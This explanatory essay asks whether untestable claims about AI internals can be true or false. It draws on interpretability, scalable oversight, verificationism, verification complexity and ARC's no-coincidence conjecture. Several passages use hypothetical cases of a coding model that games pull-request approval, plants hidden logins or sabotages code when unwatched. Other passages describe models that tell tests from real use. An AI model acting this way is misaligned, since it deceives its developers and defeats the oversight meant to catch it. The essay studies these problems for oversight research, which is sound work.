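# Claims about the inside of AI systems that cannot be tested, and how overseers can handle them

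## What kinds of claims are made about the inside of an AI system, and who has to judge them?

A claim about internals describes what happens inside an AI system rather than what it outputs. "The program it wrote crashes" is a claim about an output, which anyone can check by running the program. "It knew that the program would crash" is a claim about internals. People make such claims when they want to predict what a system will do in an untried situation, or to know whether it reached a good-looking answer for good reasons. Some of these claims may be true or false even though nobody could test them.

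The claims matter most to overseers, the people and institutions that supervise an AI system and act on what they learn about it. Overseers include developers, outside auditors and regulators. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on research priorities in AI safety, notes that developers already use their internal models to automate safety evaluation, and that nobody has verified whether those supervising models are aligned (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend). An overseer who relies on an AI monitor therefore needs to know about the inside of the monitor too.

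### Weights, activations and interpretability

Current general-purpose AI systems run on neural networks, which consist of many simple nodes arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, and afterwards they stay fixed until someone trains the network again.

Activations are the numbers that a network's nodes take on while it processes a particular input, so they exist only while the network is running and change from input to input. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes studying the weights alone as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

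*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, including why it gave a particular output. The word also names the research field that tries to improve this understanding. The field exists because developers design the training process, not the network it produces. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Someone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but the numbers are unlabeled, and a single node often responds to several unrelated things.

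### Five kinds of claim

One example can illustrate all five kinds of claim. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that writes code from plain-language instructions and submits it as pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Human programmers review the pull requests, and the model's reward in training depends on how many go live.

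| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it true | What an overseer could observe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of an activation | "While the model wrote line 40, node 7 in layer 20 stood at 3.1." | The arithmetic that the weights perform on that input | The number itself, with access to the weights and a record of the input |
| All possible inputs | "No request would lead the model to plant a hidden login in the code." | The absence of any such request among all those the model can accept | The output for each request that someone tries |
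| Mechanism behind an answer | "The model found this bug by following a variable through the loop, not by recalling a similar bug." | A match between the description and the steps of the computation | Activations, and what changes when someone alters part of the network |
| Knowledge or belief | "The model knows that this change opens a security hole." | Disputed; on a broad view, information about the hole that the network holds and that shapes its output | What the model reports, how it acts, and patterns in its activations |
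| Aim | "The model aims to get its pull requests accepted, not to write good code." | Disputed; perhaps what the model would do wherever the two aims part ways | Behaviour in the situations that someone has set up |

Claims about activations can be checked by running the same input through the same weights and measuring the result, though different chips may round the last digits differently. The only obstacle is access, since an auditor who can only send requests and read replies cannot see any activations. *Singapore Consensus 2026* reports broad agreement among researchers that deeper access allows more scrutiny. It also reports a gap between the secure auditing arrangements that are possible and those in use.

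A claim about all possible inputs is a claim about internals because it covers what the weights would do with requests nobody has sent, which no record of past outputs can show. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but confirming it by trial would mean testing every possible request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text pieces, there are 10^5000 different requests that are 1,000 pieces long. The alternative is to analyse the network well enough to certify its outputs without testing every input. Shah and colleagues list this as a possible kind of safety argument and say that the field is far from having one. Methods that put mathematical bounds on behaviour cannot yet give strong assurance about the most capable models either, according to *Singapore Consensus 2026*.

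To establish a mechanism, researchers typically follow the three steps that Sharkey and colleagues call reverse engineering: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal. One small network that had learned modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, rather than carrying digits as a person might. Researchers recognised this only in retrospect. Asking a model how it got its answer is no substitute for this work, because its explanation need not describe the process that produced the answer. A harder and disputed question is whether the weights always determine one correct description of the mechanism.

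People disagree about what it means for an AI system to know something. Shah and colleagues deliberately use a wide definition. Roughly, a system "knows" about a factor behind its output if it could in principle predict that factor, even when it cannot put the factor into words. It would be enough for a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property off the activations, to detect the factor. By analogy, they say, a person's unconscious biases would count as things the person knows. Many people would use the word more narrowly. Two overseers could look at the same probe reading from the code-writing model, agree that the model contains information about the security hole, and still disagree about whether it knows of the hole. Researchers use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses in its computation but does not report, but the term does not settle this disagreement.

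Claims about a system's aims are even harder to judge. In the imagined case, wanting to write good code and wanting to get pull requests accepted fit the training record equally well. The two aims lead to different behaviour only later, when the developers have grown confident and give the model more permissions and less review. An overseer could try to recreate those conditions in a test, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly tell test settings from real use, so good conduct in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The model may also have no coherent aims. *Singapore Consensus 2026* states that scientists largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, "if any", and that alignment research therefore deals in practice with behaviour.

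### Four things that are easy to confuse

The question about the 10^5000 requests has an answer that nobody can reach, but "if any" raises the possibility that a question about aims has no answer. We need to distinguish four properties of a claim here.

- A claim has a *meaning* if a competent listener can tell what it says. "Layer 20 is more sincere than layer 19" has none until someone explains what sincerity in a layer would be.
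- It has a *truth value* if it is true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. "Most of the work on this bug happened in the middle layers" is easy to follow, yet nothing makes it true or false until someone fixes a measure of work.
- It is *testable in principle* if some procedure, at whatever cost, would show whether it is true.
- It is *testable with available means* if there is a feasible test, a procedure that overseers could carry out with the time, computing power and access they have.

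A claim can have one of these properties and lack the next. Suppose that the code-writing model answered a request last year and nobody kept a copy of the request or the reply. Node 7 had a definite value at the time, so a claim about that value is either true or false, but quite possibly no procedure could now recover the value, even in principle. The claim about hidden logins is testable in principle, because the model accepts requests only up to a certain length, so their number is finite and a machine with unlimited time could try them all. Testing the claim this way is hopeless in practice.

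Many bad arguments treat one item on this list as if it settled another. Some people go from the bottom of the list to the top, arguing that because nobody can test whether the model has aims, the question is meaningless. It is just as common to go the other way and argue that because everyone understands the question of what the model really believes, there must be a fact that answers it.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build part of this separation into a formal model of a person reviewing an AI's claim. They assume that every statement under review has a fixed truth value, either true or false. These values are the ground truth, meaning the correct answers, known independently of the method under test. Neither the person nor the AI can look them up during the review. The model excludes statements without a definite truth value, so its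 guarantees do not apply to claims about aims if those claims turn out to have none.

Their work also shows that testability is a matter of degree. In one example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a long schedule contains a conflict. The organiser checks one of its J requirements at random, and a schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J. If the schedule has a thousand requirements and a single conflict, the check provides some evidence, but very little. For the same reason, random trials provide little evidence about whether a system has a hidden login that one rare request would trigger. Whether a test is feasible also depends on who carries it out. Zhang and colleagues note that a check can be informative in principle but too hard for a person to do, such as verifying a long proof in one pass.

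### Why capability matters

An overseer with the weights and enough computing power can rerun any network, however capable, and get the same numbers. But as systems improve, overseers lose the ability to go through the reasoning and judge whether it supports the answer. When a weak model flags a bug on line 40, a programmer can read that line and find out if the model is wrong. Over many such cases, the programmer learns when to trust it.

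This breaks down when the system is better than its overseer. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to grade a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go far above human level. A brilliant move and a blunder may look alike to the grader, who would then like to look inside the system to see whether it "expects" the move to win or has only learned to play moves that graders like. Shah and colleagues call the ideal *informed oversight*. Overseers could rule out misalignment, meaning harm that a system knowingly causes against its developers' intent, if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. This ideal depends mostly on claims about what the system knows, which are among the hardest to test.

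One response is to give the human something easier to judge. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that reviewers who can no longer assess every change an AI makes to a codebase should instead assess the decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy, because these are short, stable and far fewer. This seems sensible for software quality, but it does not reveal the model's aims, since a model whose only aim is to get its pull requests accepted would also satisfy every contract.

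### Scalable oversight, amplification and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let limited overseers supervise systems more capable than themselves. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the problem as how to make good use of scarce human supervision in training. Scalable oversight remains mostly a research topic. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no known documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Two proposals from 2018 dominate the theory. In both, AI systems help a judge, the person or weaker model that gives the verdict.

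Amplification, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it, breaks a hard evaluation into subproblems that humans can supervise and recombine. For example, a person judging whether a large change to a program is safe might ask AI assistants whether each function checks its input and how it handles passwords, and then combine the answers. Developers train a model on the combined result, and that model can serve as a better assistant for harder questions.

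Debate sets two AI systems, often two copies of the same one, against each other before a judge. Each tries to expose flaws in what the other has said. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a lawyer has to check a contract of several thousand pages. Checking all of it would take a very long time, but the lawyer could quickly judge a few lines that one debater singles out as defective. The method depends on lies being easier to expose than to sustain, and much current research is about whether they are.

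Both methods are also meant to draw out what a system knows. If a debater gives an answer that is not the best it has, its opponent, which has the same knowledge, can point this out and win. This works only if the knowledge can be put into words. Shah and colleagues point out that some of it may not be, because a model may act on statistical patterns from a huge body of data or on concepts that have no short description. Neither debater would then have an argument to show the judge.

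## Can a claim be true or false when no feasible test exists?

The best-known argument for answering no comes from logical positivism, a philosophical movement that began in Vienna in the 1920s. Its members held that the meaning of a sentence depends on the observations that would support or undermine it, so a sentence that no observation could bear on states nothing and is neither true nor false. An overseer who agreed could dismiss some questions about the inside of an AI system as meaningless instead of leaving them unanswered.

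### The verification principle

The philosopher A. J. Ayer turned this idea into a test in *Ayer's Verificationism*, an excerpt from his 1936 book *Language, Truth and Logic*. Under this test, a sentence has factual meaning for a person only if that person knows what observations would lead them to accept or reject it. Any other sentence is either a tautology, true by the meanings of its words, or a "pseudo-proposition". Ayer's example of a pseudo-proposition was a metaphysician's remark that "the Absolute" takes part in evolution but cannot itself evolve.

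Ayer required only that observations could in principle make a claim probable. No rocket of his day could reach the far side of the moon, but he knew what he would look for there, so the claim that it has mountains was verifiable in principle and therefore meaningful. He asked for probability rather than conclusive proof because no finite series of observations can prove that arsenic is always poisonous.

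With these two concessions, the principle supports answering no much less than people often suppose. The claim that no request would lead the code-writing model to plant a hidden login easily meets the principle, since anyone can describe what would refute it. The claim about node 7's value on last year's lost request meets it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains that Ayer counted the evidence someone would have if they could travel back in time as part of the meaning of a statement about the past, and an engineer at the machine could have read off the number. Concluding that a claim is neither true nor false because nobody can test it requires a stronger principle, that only tests people can actually carry out count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle*, Rudolf Carnap, one of the leading positivists, had already rejected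 that principle in 1928 because it would make many scientific hypotheses meaningless.

Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, also separated two properties that Ayer's phrase "in principle" conflates. A sentence is *confirmable* if we know what conditions would confirm it, and *testable* if we also know how to bring them about. "The model would sabotage the code if it had conclusive evidence that nobody was watching" is confirmable, but it is testable only if someone can produce that evidence artificially.

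That sentence describes a disposition, something that a thing would do under certain conditions, and Carnap found dispositions hard to define. Suppose that "soluble in water" means "whenever it is in water, it dissolves". A match that burned up yesterday without ever touching water then counts as soluble, because it never failed to dissolve in water. Carnap replaced the definition with a conditional: if a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This conditional doesn't determine whether the match was soluble. Carnap could still call it insoluble, but only because it was made of wood and he knew how wood behaves. A model that its developers deleted before it met a certain situation is much like the match. If the weights survive, however, anyone who has them and knows which input to supply can run the model and see what happens.

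### Why the principle failed

Ayer wanted a definition exact enough to separate meaningful sentences from meaningless ones, and he never found one. His first attempt counted a sentence as meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entailed an observation that those premises alone did not entail. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that nothing restricted the other premises. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives the example "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red." Together with that premise, "The Absolute is lazy" entails "This is red" and so qualifies as meaningful. A similar premise can be written for any sentence, so the definition rules nothing out.

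Ayer therefore restricted the premises in the second edition (1946). A sentence is *directly verifiable* if it reports an observation or if, together with observation sentences, it entails a further observation sentence that they do not entail alone. It is *indirectly verifiable* if it does the same with the help of premises that are analytic (true by meaning), directly verifiable or already shown to be indirectly verifiable. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that this definition also admits every sentence as verifiable. Take three observation sentences, p, q and r, none of which entails another, and let s be any nonsensical sentence. Church built the compound sentence "either (not p, and q) or (r, and not s)" and argued as follows.

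1. Add p to the compound. The first half is now impossible, so r follows. Since p alone does not entail r, the compound is directly verifiable.
2. Add s to the compound instead. The second half is now impossible, so q follows. If the compound does not entail q by itself, s is indirectly verifiable and therefore meaningful.
3. If the compound does entail q by itself, then so does its second half, "r, and not s". Since r alone does not entail q, "not s" is directly verifiable, and a sentence whose negation is meaningful is meaningful too.

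Church's proof refutes a definition, and someone might still write a better one. W. V. O. Quine's 1951 objection is more fundamental. Quine argued that evidence tests sentences only in groups, so no sentence has its own set of confirming observations. Suppose that an overseer trains a probe on a model's activations, and the probe's output indicates that the model contains information about a security hole. The probe then fails on new code. The overseer can give up the claim about the model, or decide that the training labels were wrong or that the new code was too unlike the old. The failure counts against the claim and the assumptions together, but doesn't show which to drop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayer himself accepted that theories have to be tested as wholes. If they do, one cannot tell from a single claim about internals that no evidence could ever bear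 on it, because a new auxiliary assumption may later connect it to something observable.

Critics also applied the principle to itself. No observation seems to show that only verifiable sentences have factual meaning, and the principle is not true by definition either, since metaphysicians use the word "meaning" differently without contradicting themselves. So the principle looks like a pseudo-proposition by its own standard. Melogno (2014), in *Verificationism and Self-Refutation*, argues that the logical empiricists had adequate replies to this charge. One such reply treats the principle as a proposal about how to speak, which does not have to be true. It draws on Carnap, who compared several possible requirements for an empiricist language and called the choice between them "a matter of practical decision".

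I think this reply saves the principle, but the principle then no longer supports the conclusion an overseer might have wanted from it. A regulator can sensibly give no weight to claims for which nobody can describe any possible evidence, but adopting that rule does not stop the claims from being true or false.

### Dummett and truth beyond all evidence

Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher, reached a related conclusion by asking what it is to understand a sentence. He concluded that meaning has to rest on the conditions under which a speaker could recognise a sentence as true. Most people assume that understanding a sentence means knowing what would make it true. Dummett argued that speakers must be able to show this knowledge in how they use the sentence, or nobody could teach it to a child or find out that two people mean the same thing by it. A speaker shows that they understand "This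 match is lit" by agreeing when the match is burning and disagreeing when it is not. But if a sentence could be true beyond all possible evidence, a speaker could show only which evidence they would accept, and not that they grasp some further condition that might hold without leaving a trace. The theory of debate uses a related idea, that a claim is true if its defender has a winning strategy against every critic.

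Dummett argued that we have no right to assume that every untestable sentence is either true or false, though he did not call such sentences meaningless. In a 1959 paper, he imagined a man named Jones, now dead, who never faced danger in his life. If "Jones was brave" means that he would have acted bravely in danger, and nothing anyone could ever learn about him bears on this, Dummett saw no reason to insist that the sentence must be true or false. The claim that a deleted model would have deceived its operators in a situation that never arose has the same form.

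Defenders of the ordinary view reply that people understand sentences by understanding their parts. An engineer learns what "node 7 stood at 3.1" means from cases where the number is on the screen. The words keep that meaning when somebody loses the log, so the engineer needs no special ability to understand the untestable case. This reply is convincing for activations, where the checkable and uncheckable cases differ only in which records survive. It is weaker for "the model believes that it is in a test", because people disagree about what would count as a checkable case.

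### Fitch's proof

Dummett's view seems to commit him to the principle that every truth is knowable, meaning that somebody could know it at some time. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that challenges this principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Fitch got the idea in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom historians identified sixty years later as Alonzo Church.

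Suppose the sentence "Node 7 stood above 3 on the lost request" is true but nobody ever knows it. Then the longer sentence "Node 7 stood above 3 on the lost request, and nobody ever knows that it did" is also true. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know this longer sentence. That person would know both halves, including that node 7 stood above 3. But only truths can be known, so the second half would also be true, and nobody would know that node 7 stood above 3. This is a contradiction, so nobody could know the longer sentence, even though it is true.

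If there is a truth that nobody ever learns, there is also a truth that nobody could learn. Equivalently, if every truth is knowable, then every truth is known by somebody at some time, which is absurd. With K for "somebody at some time knows that" and ◇ for "it is possible that", the proof derives ∀p(p → Kp) from ∀p(p → ◇Kp).

Followers of Dummett can block the last step by replacing classical logic with intuitionistic logic, in which showing that a claim's denial is contradictory does not establish the claim. They must then accept "there are no unknown truths", but not "every truth is known". This still leaves them with a serious problem, because it follows in intuitionistic logic that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. In the case of the lost request, nobody will ever know that node 7 stood above 3, so it is false that it did. Nobody will ever know that it did not, so that is false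 too. To avoid this contradiction, the intuitionist has to deny that any statement stays undecided, and express our ignorance by the weaker "not every statement is decided". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers find the appeal to intuitionistic logic unsatisfying by itself.

Fitch's proof shows only that nobody could know the conjunction. It leaves open whether anyone could know the plain fact about node 7. Dummett later responded by restricting his principle to basic statements, which excludes such conjunctions. The proof therefore defeats the general argument that a claim is not true if nobody could know it, but it does not show that any particular claim about internals has a truth value.

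### A network with 300 binary inputs

Mathematics determines whether some claims about networks are true. Suppose a network takes an input of 300 digits, each 0 or 1, and outputs one number. Its weights and rounding rules are fixed, and an output above 10 raises an alarm. The claim "No input raises the alarm" is then either true or false, because the weights and rounding rules determine the output for every input.

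There are 2^300 possible inputs, about 2 × 10^90, and the arithmetic gives one definite output for each. Either at least one output is above 10 or none is, so the claim is true or false, and a single counterexample would refute it. An intuitionist can agree, because a finite procedure would decide the question. Only strict finitists would object, because they accept a procedure only if somebody could finish it. Dummett argued against them that "feasible" is too vague to set that limit. One run is feasible, and adding one run never seems to turn a feasible number into an unfeasible one, yet enough additions lead to 2^300 runs, which nobody could finish.

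A machine that performed 10^18 runs a second would need about 6 × 10^64 years to try every input. Random trials are feasible but show much less. After a trillion of them without an alarm, an overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 inputs in a trillion raise it. Even within that limit, about 6 × 10^78 inputs could raise it. If exactly one input raises the alarm, the chance that a trillion trials would find it is about 5 in 10^79.

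Whether a feasible test exists depends on the network's structure as well as its size, because some structures make it unnecessary to check every input. Suppose the network only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The output is highest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every other input is 0. Adding up the positive weights takes fewer than 300 additions, and if the total is 10 or less, no input raises the alarm. A pocket calculator is enough to settle the claim, even though the number of inputs is the same as before.

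### What is proved about checking and explaining networks

Most networks have more structure than the adding machine above. A common kind of node, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off, and a network with m ReLUs can have up to 2^m on-off patterns. Within one pattern, the network is as simple as the adding machine, but anyone analyzing the whole network has to account for all the patterns.

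Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Whether some input raises the alarm is such a problem, since the input itself is the proof and one run checks it. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. A fast method that worked on all ReLU networks would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, including scheduling and route-planning problems for which nobody has found a fast method in decades of trying.

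With binary inputs, logical conditions are easy to translate into a ReLU network. For the condition "x1 or not x2 or x3", a ReLU that computes max(0, 1 − (x1 + (1 − x2) + x3)) gives 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. The network can have one such node for each condition in a long list, add up their values, and raise the alarm only when the total is 0. An input then raises the alarm exactly when it meets every condition. Deciding whether such an input exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

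An input that raises the alarm is a short proof that such an input exists. Overseers usually want to establish the opposite, that *no* input raises the alarm, and nobody knows a form of short proof that would cover every such case. If there were one, two classes of problems called NP and coNP would be the same, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

Finding circuits, the parts of a network that account for some behaviour, can also be intractable. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), proved this for many versions of the task in multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network. Several versions stay intractable even when the circuit is small or an approximate answer will do. They also found more modest questions that can be answered efficiently. These results concern how hard it is to find a circuit that meets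 a given definition, not whether only one circuit meets it.

### What worst-case hardness does not show

These worst-case theorems show that, on standard assumptions, no method can be both fast and correct on every network as networks grow. A quick answer could still exist for any particular network, and the networks that people train may be very unlike the ones that encode logic puzzles.

Alongside its hardness proof, *Reluplex* presents a method that lets ReLU constraints be temporarily violated, repairs them as it goes, and splits a node into its on and off cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tried it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so a naive search might have to check up to 2^300 patterns. They still verified properties of these networks, which were ten times larger than those earlier methods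 could analyse. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to image-processing networks, many nodes never need splitting.

Success on 300 nodes does not show that the method will work on a leading language model, which has billions of weights and where even writing down the property to verify is hard. Hard cases also need not be rare. Ilango and Lombardi (2025) showed that, if a strong form of program obfuscation exists, worst-case hardness can be converted into average-case hardness for a standard circuit problem. But the average is over circuits from a specially designed distribution, and ordinary training may produce nothing like it. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can have hidden properties that no efficient method can detect. So part of what matters to an overseer is who built the network and whether they wanted it to be easy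 to check.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Some true claims of the form "no input does this" probably have no short proof, but one can ask for something weaker. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has made a precise conjecture about short explanations that are weaker than proofs. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

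ARC's version is about reversible circuits, which are built from gates that can also run backwards, so that no two inputs give the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a verification algorithm V, running in polynomial time, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

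- For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

With n = 100 the circuit has 300 input bits, like the network above. About 1.6 × 10^60 inputs end in a hundred zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of an output that also ends in a hundred zeros, so there should be about 10^30 violations. The chance of none is roughly e^(−2^100). Yet a trillion random trials would almost certainly find no violation even in an ordinary circuit, so sampling cannot distinguish a circuit that has property P from one that doesn't. Some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that there is always a reason when a circuit has property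 P, and that a short string can convey it.

The 99% makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP. If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, its advice strings would be full proofs, but V may sometimes accept such a circuit. Some circuits, for example, leave their first hundred bits unchanged and scramble the other two hundred. The first hundred bits don't affect whether an input is a violation, so violations come in blocks of 2^100. The expected number of violations is still about 10^30, but that is only one block on average, and the chance of having none rises to about 37%. Since some of these circuits will have property P by luck, V has to treat their structure as sufficient reason to accept, and it will then also accept circuits that have a violation. An overseer with a valid π would know that the claim is no longer outrageous, but not that it is true.

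If the conjecture is true and carries over to trained networks, any property of a network that would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance has a short explanation that a machine can check. People might not understand the explanation, and ARC does not require that they do. The explanation could still be hard to find, and the conjecture does not cover properties that would be unsurprising by chance. For example, if only one in ten comparable networks had an input that raises the alarm, it would be unsurprising for a network to have none. The conjecture would then not guarantee an explanation, and the overseer would need other evidence.

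The conjecture itself may be true but unprovable. The Alignment Research Center thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by sheer luck. The center still thinks somebody could find a specific V that very likely works.

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in February 2025. At that point, ARC described the conjecture as partly "load-bearing" for its research agenda but had not worked on it directly for some time. A month later, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger versions. No proof or refutation appears to have been published by early December 2026.

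ARC has since turned to a related idea, the matching sampling principle, which Winer (2026) describes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. It holds that a "mechanistic" method can use a network's weights to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as random sampling can. For the alarm network, such a method would estimate how many inputs raise the alarm without first having to find one. Winer hopes to detect structure as training adds it to a model and pass it to the estimator as advice, so that no one has to search for explanations afterwards. ARC already has a mechanistic method that beats random sampling on wide networks with random weights, but has not formally defined "mechanistic".

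*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that a stronger conjecture failed. The squared error of random sampling shrinks like 1/t after t samples, so the sum of these errors grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps its own sum finite, and so does strictly better than sampling. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture, and ARC verified it with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and it concerns a different statement from the no-coincidence conjecture. Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small setback for ARC's wider agenda, but they have largely given up trying to define "mechanistic" formally in this way.

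## Do a network's weights settle which mechanism it runs?

The alarm network's weights fix its output for every input, so a claim about its outputs is true or false even if nobody can check it. Claims about mechanisms are less straightforward. Suppose an overseer has every weight and activation of the code-writing model and asks whether it found a bug by following a variable through a loop or by recalling a similar bug. "Following a variable" is the overseer's description, so someone still has to say which of those numbers it describes. When several incompatible explanations meet the same criteria equally well, researchers call the problem non-identifiability, a term from statistics.

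### How researchers test a mechanism

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. One algorithm a network might plausibly run compares the first pair and stores the result as B1, compares the second pair and stores the result as B2, and then checks whether B1 equals B2.

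1. They choose a part of the network that is supposed to hold B1.
2. They pick two inputs. In the base input both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". In the source input the first pair does not match.
3. They run the network on the source input and record the activations in the chosen part. Then they run it on the base input, overwrite that part with the recorded activations, and let the rest of the computation continue.
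4. They make the same change in the algorithm. B1 is now "different" and B2 is still "same", so the algorithm answers "no". They check whether the network does too.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. If they always agree, for every variable, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts the effects of changes made inside the network.

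Trained networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply a mapping that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates, and then swap some of those coordinates instead of a set of neurons. In a network trained on the pairs task, Geiger and other researchers found no set of neurons that held B1, but they found a match after rotating the coordinates. The result of the test therefore depends on which mappings researchers allow.

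### Counting rival explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively, because finding even one good circuit in a large network can be intractable. One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from logic gates. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same four outputs but use different intermediate values, so you would have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

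The researchers ran one search starting from the network and another starting from the algorithm. In the first, they listed the network's possible circuits and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. They then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting the activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit. In the second, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that passed the interchange test every time. They found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

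As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

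Some of the disagreements in these counts are mild. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but the difference would not matter to someone who only wants to know how the network computes XOR. Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR alone, and they conflict only when someone claims that one of them is *the* mechanism. The two algorithms conflict more seriously, because they describe different steps and both pass the strictest test in use.

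### With a free choice of mapping, every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any mapping at all, every algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on every network that solves the task. The proof needs four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
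- Every layer has some setting that produces each possible output.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order.

The theorem holds because a complicated enough mapping can compute the algorithm itself. Each layer's activations still identify the input, so the mapping can calculate B1 for that input and make the result a coordinate of the layer. After the swap, the mapping has to turn the coordinates back into activations, and it can use activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm gives. The network's own steps put almost no constraint on the mapping.

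The researchers trained flexible mappings on Pythia, a family of small language models. The models' task was to complete sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" comes next, the right continuation is "Juana". The mappings reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only after the model had been trained. The flexible mappings also failed on names that were not in their own training data, which suggests that they had memorised patterns instead of finding a mechanism.

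### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Hilary Putnam raised this problem for ordinary physical systems in 1988, when he argued that every such system runs every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument using a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can label its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. If we define "a" as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and "b" as "in s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. A similar definition works for any other automaton. John Searle's version, quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), is that any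 sufficiently complex object runs any program under some description. If that is right, having a mind can't consist in running the right program, because a rock would run that program too.

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only one run. A system that runs a program must be one that would also have done the right thing in circumstances that never came up. Nothing in Putnam's construction ensures that the rock would still have moved from state "a" to state "b" under slightly different conditions. Any states the automaton did not visit must also correspond to something in the rock that would have behaved correctly.

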